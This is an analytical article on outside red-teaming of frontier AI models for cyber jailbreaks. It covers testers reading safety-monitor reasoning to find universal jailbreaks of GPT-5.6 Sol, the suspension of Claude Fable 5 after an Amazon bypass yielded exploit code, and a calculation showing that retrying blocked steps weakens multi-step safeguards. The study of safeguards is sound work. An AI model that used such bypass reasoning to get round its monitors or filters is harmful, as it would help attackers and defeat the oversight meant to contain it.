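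Private contractors get access through agreements with individual companies, and bounty programmes pay people for jailbreaks that meet published conditions. The help these testers get beyond ordinary access can be quite small. In Anthropic's 2025 public test, for example, participants got an automatic grade for each reply but could not see the classifiers' scores.

### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

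OpenAI gave outside testers much more information before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Four private teams began work on 3 June, using an interface that behaved like the product but also returned the classifiers' labels in real time. They could also read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the safety monitor, a second model that decides whether to block a reply. UK AISI had the same information, plus the exact wording of the policy the monitor enforces.

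UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing OpenAI's Sol, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing programs or inputs that exploit them. These jailbreaks seemed to leave its abilities intact, unlike the disguises that had made Claude Opus 4 worse at science. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. These details come from OpenAI, since UK AISI's blog has no separate post on Sol's safeguards.

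OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, spending more than 700,000 hours of computation on the equivalent of A100 graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. It measured the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards at the time of the first tests | 10.0% |
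| Jailbreak, after further safeguards | 0% |

The last row applies only to this attack. OpenAI has all the access to its own models that Casper and colleagues ask for, yet outsiders still found jailbreaks that it then had to fix. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two sets of tests came first, so some of UK AISI's jailbreaks may have preceded the final safeguards. Still, the case suggests that a developer's own staff, even with fuller access, can't replace testers with other ideas.

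It is less clear how much the extra access helped the outside testers. OpenAI believes the access let them probe weak points far more systematically than they could have through the ordinary product, but reports no comparison. UK AISI had already found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Attacks on another defence, MELON, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked, which is some evidence that such knowledge matters.

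OpenAI could measure the effect of seeing the labels and the monitor's reasoning by showing them to only one of two equally skilled teams given the same number of hours. The findings are good evidence that universal jailbreaks of Sol existed, but without such a test they give little indication of how quickly a criminal would have found one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work, while Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest filters Anthropic had used. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's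 own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Shortly after the launch, somebody claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A separate report by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had far greater consequences. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a bypass its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

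Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive forbidding access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

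Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

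Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique over 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hindustan Times reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement.

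### What a narrow jailbreak proves

The Amazon bypass is consistent with the earlier tests, which found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had stated at launch that narrower ones were likely. The disagreement is about whether a narrow jailbreak is a reason to withdraw a model.

Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A bypass can therefore unblock some of these requests without unblocking dangerous ones, and Anthropic said this was true of the Amazon finding. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked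 what ordinary defenders would ask, and that defenders need models that answer such questions.

A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the same bypass matters more in a stronger model because the next person may use it for something weaker models can't do.

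Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly answers this concern. It shows that Amazon obtained nothing unusual, but that may be because the software Amazon chose contained only easy vulnerabilities. A more informative test would use the same technique on software whose vulnerabilities only Mythos can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but does not describe running such a test.

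The exploit code also poses a problem for Anthropic's account. In a later description of its filters, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should refuse, so this one result seems to have gone beyond the safety margin. It was harmless only because Haiku could have written the same code.

OpenAI gives another reason for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks, which is that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack needs n steps and the jailbreak gets each one past the safeguards with probability p, the chance of completing all of them without a block is

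pⁿ.

If a jailbreak works on each of 50 steps with an independent probability of 0.9, it has about a 0.5% chance of getting through all of them without a block. But an attacker who can repeat blocked steps needs about 56 attempts on average. OpenAI's claim that costs rise exponentially is convincing only if a block ends the attack, for instance because the vendor closes the account. Otherwise, a narrow jailbreak is limited mainly by the steps on which it never works.

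### A scale for severity

The parties had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, developed with Amazon and other partners, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same from other available tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
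| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The Amazon bypass would presumably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's account is right.

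Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a well-known trick of little use could score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, while a secret technique that helps experts a great deal could score 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. The assessor can correct this by raising the level, but is not required to.

The capability axis is the most contentious because it depends on what other tools and models are available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for old vulnerabilities, but it also means that a jailbreak of one company's model gets a lower severity score when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

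The comparison also takes time. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the Amazon report, but the order to withdraw the models came within a day of Amazon's call. In this case, the published comparison came from the company whose product was under suspicion. A scale that everyone accepts would settle such disputes faster only if officials could check the capability score themselves.

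### Testers without an invitation

Testers who work for a vendor or a government usually work under an agreement that defines what they may do. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In such programmes, the vendor decides which findings count.

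Independent researchers without an agreement have less protection. OpenAI may disable the account of anyone who tries to get around its filters, which is what an honest tester does. The legal safeguards that Casper and colleagues describe mostly protect developers from leaks by auditors. Independent testers need protection from developers, so that a company can't respond to an embarrassing result with a ban or a lawsuit.

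The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, to any written reasoning, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models similar to ones already judged safe are exempt. The companies also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service and not misusing customers' data. They can provide access through an interface or on their own premises, so the code doesn't oblige them to hand over the weights. They also set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and researchers whom no company accepts are limited to ordinary accounts and bound by the terms of use.
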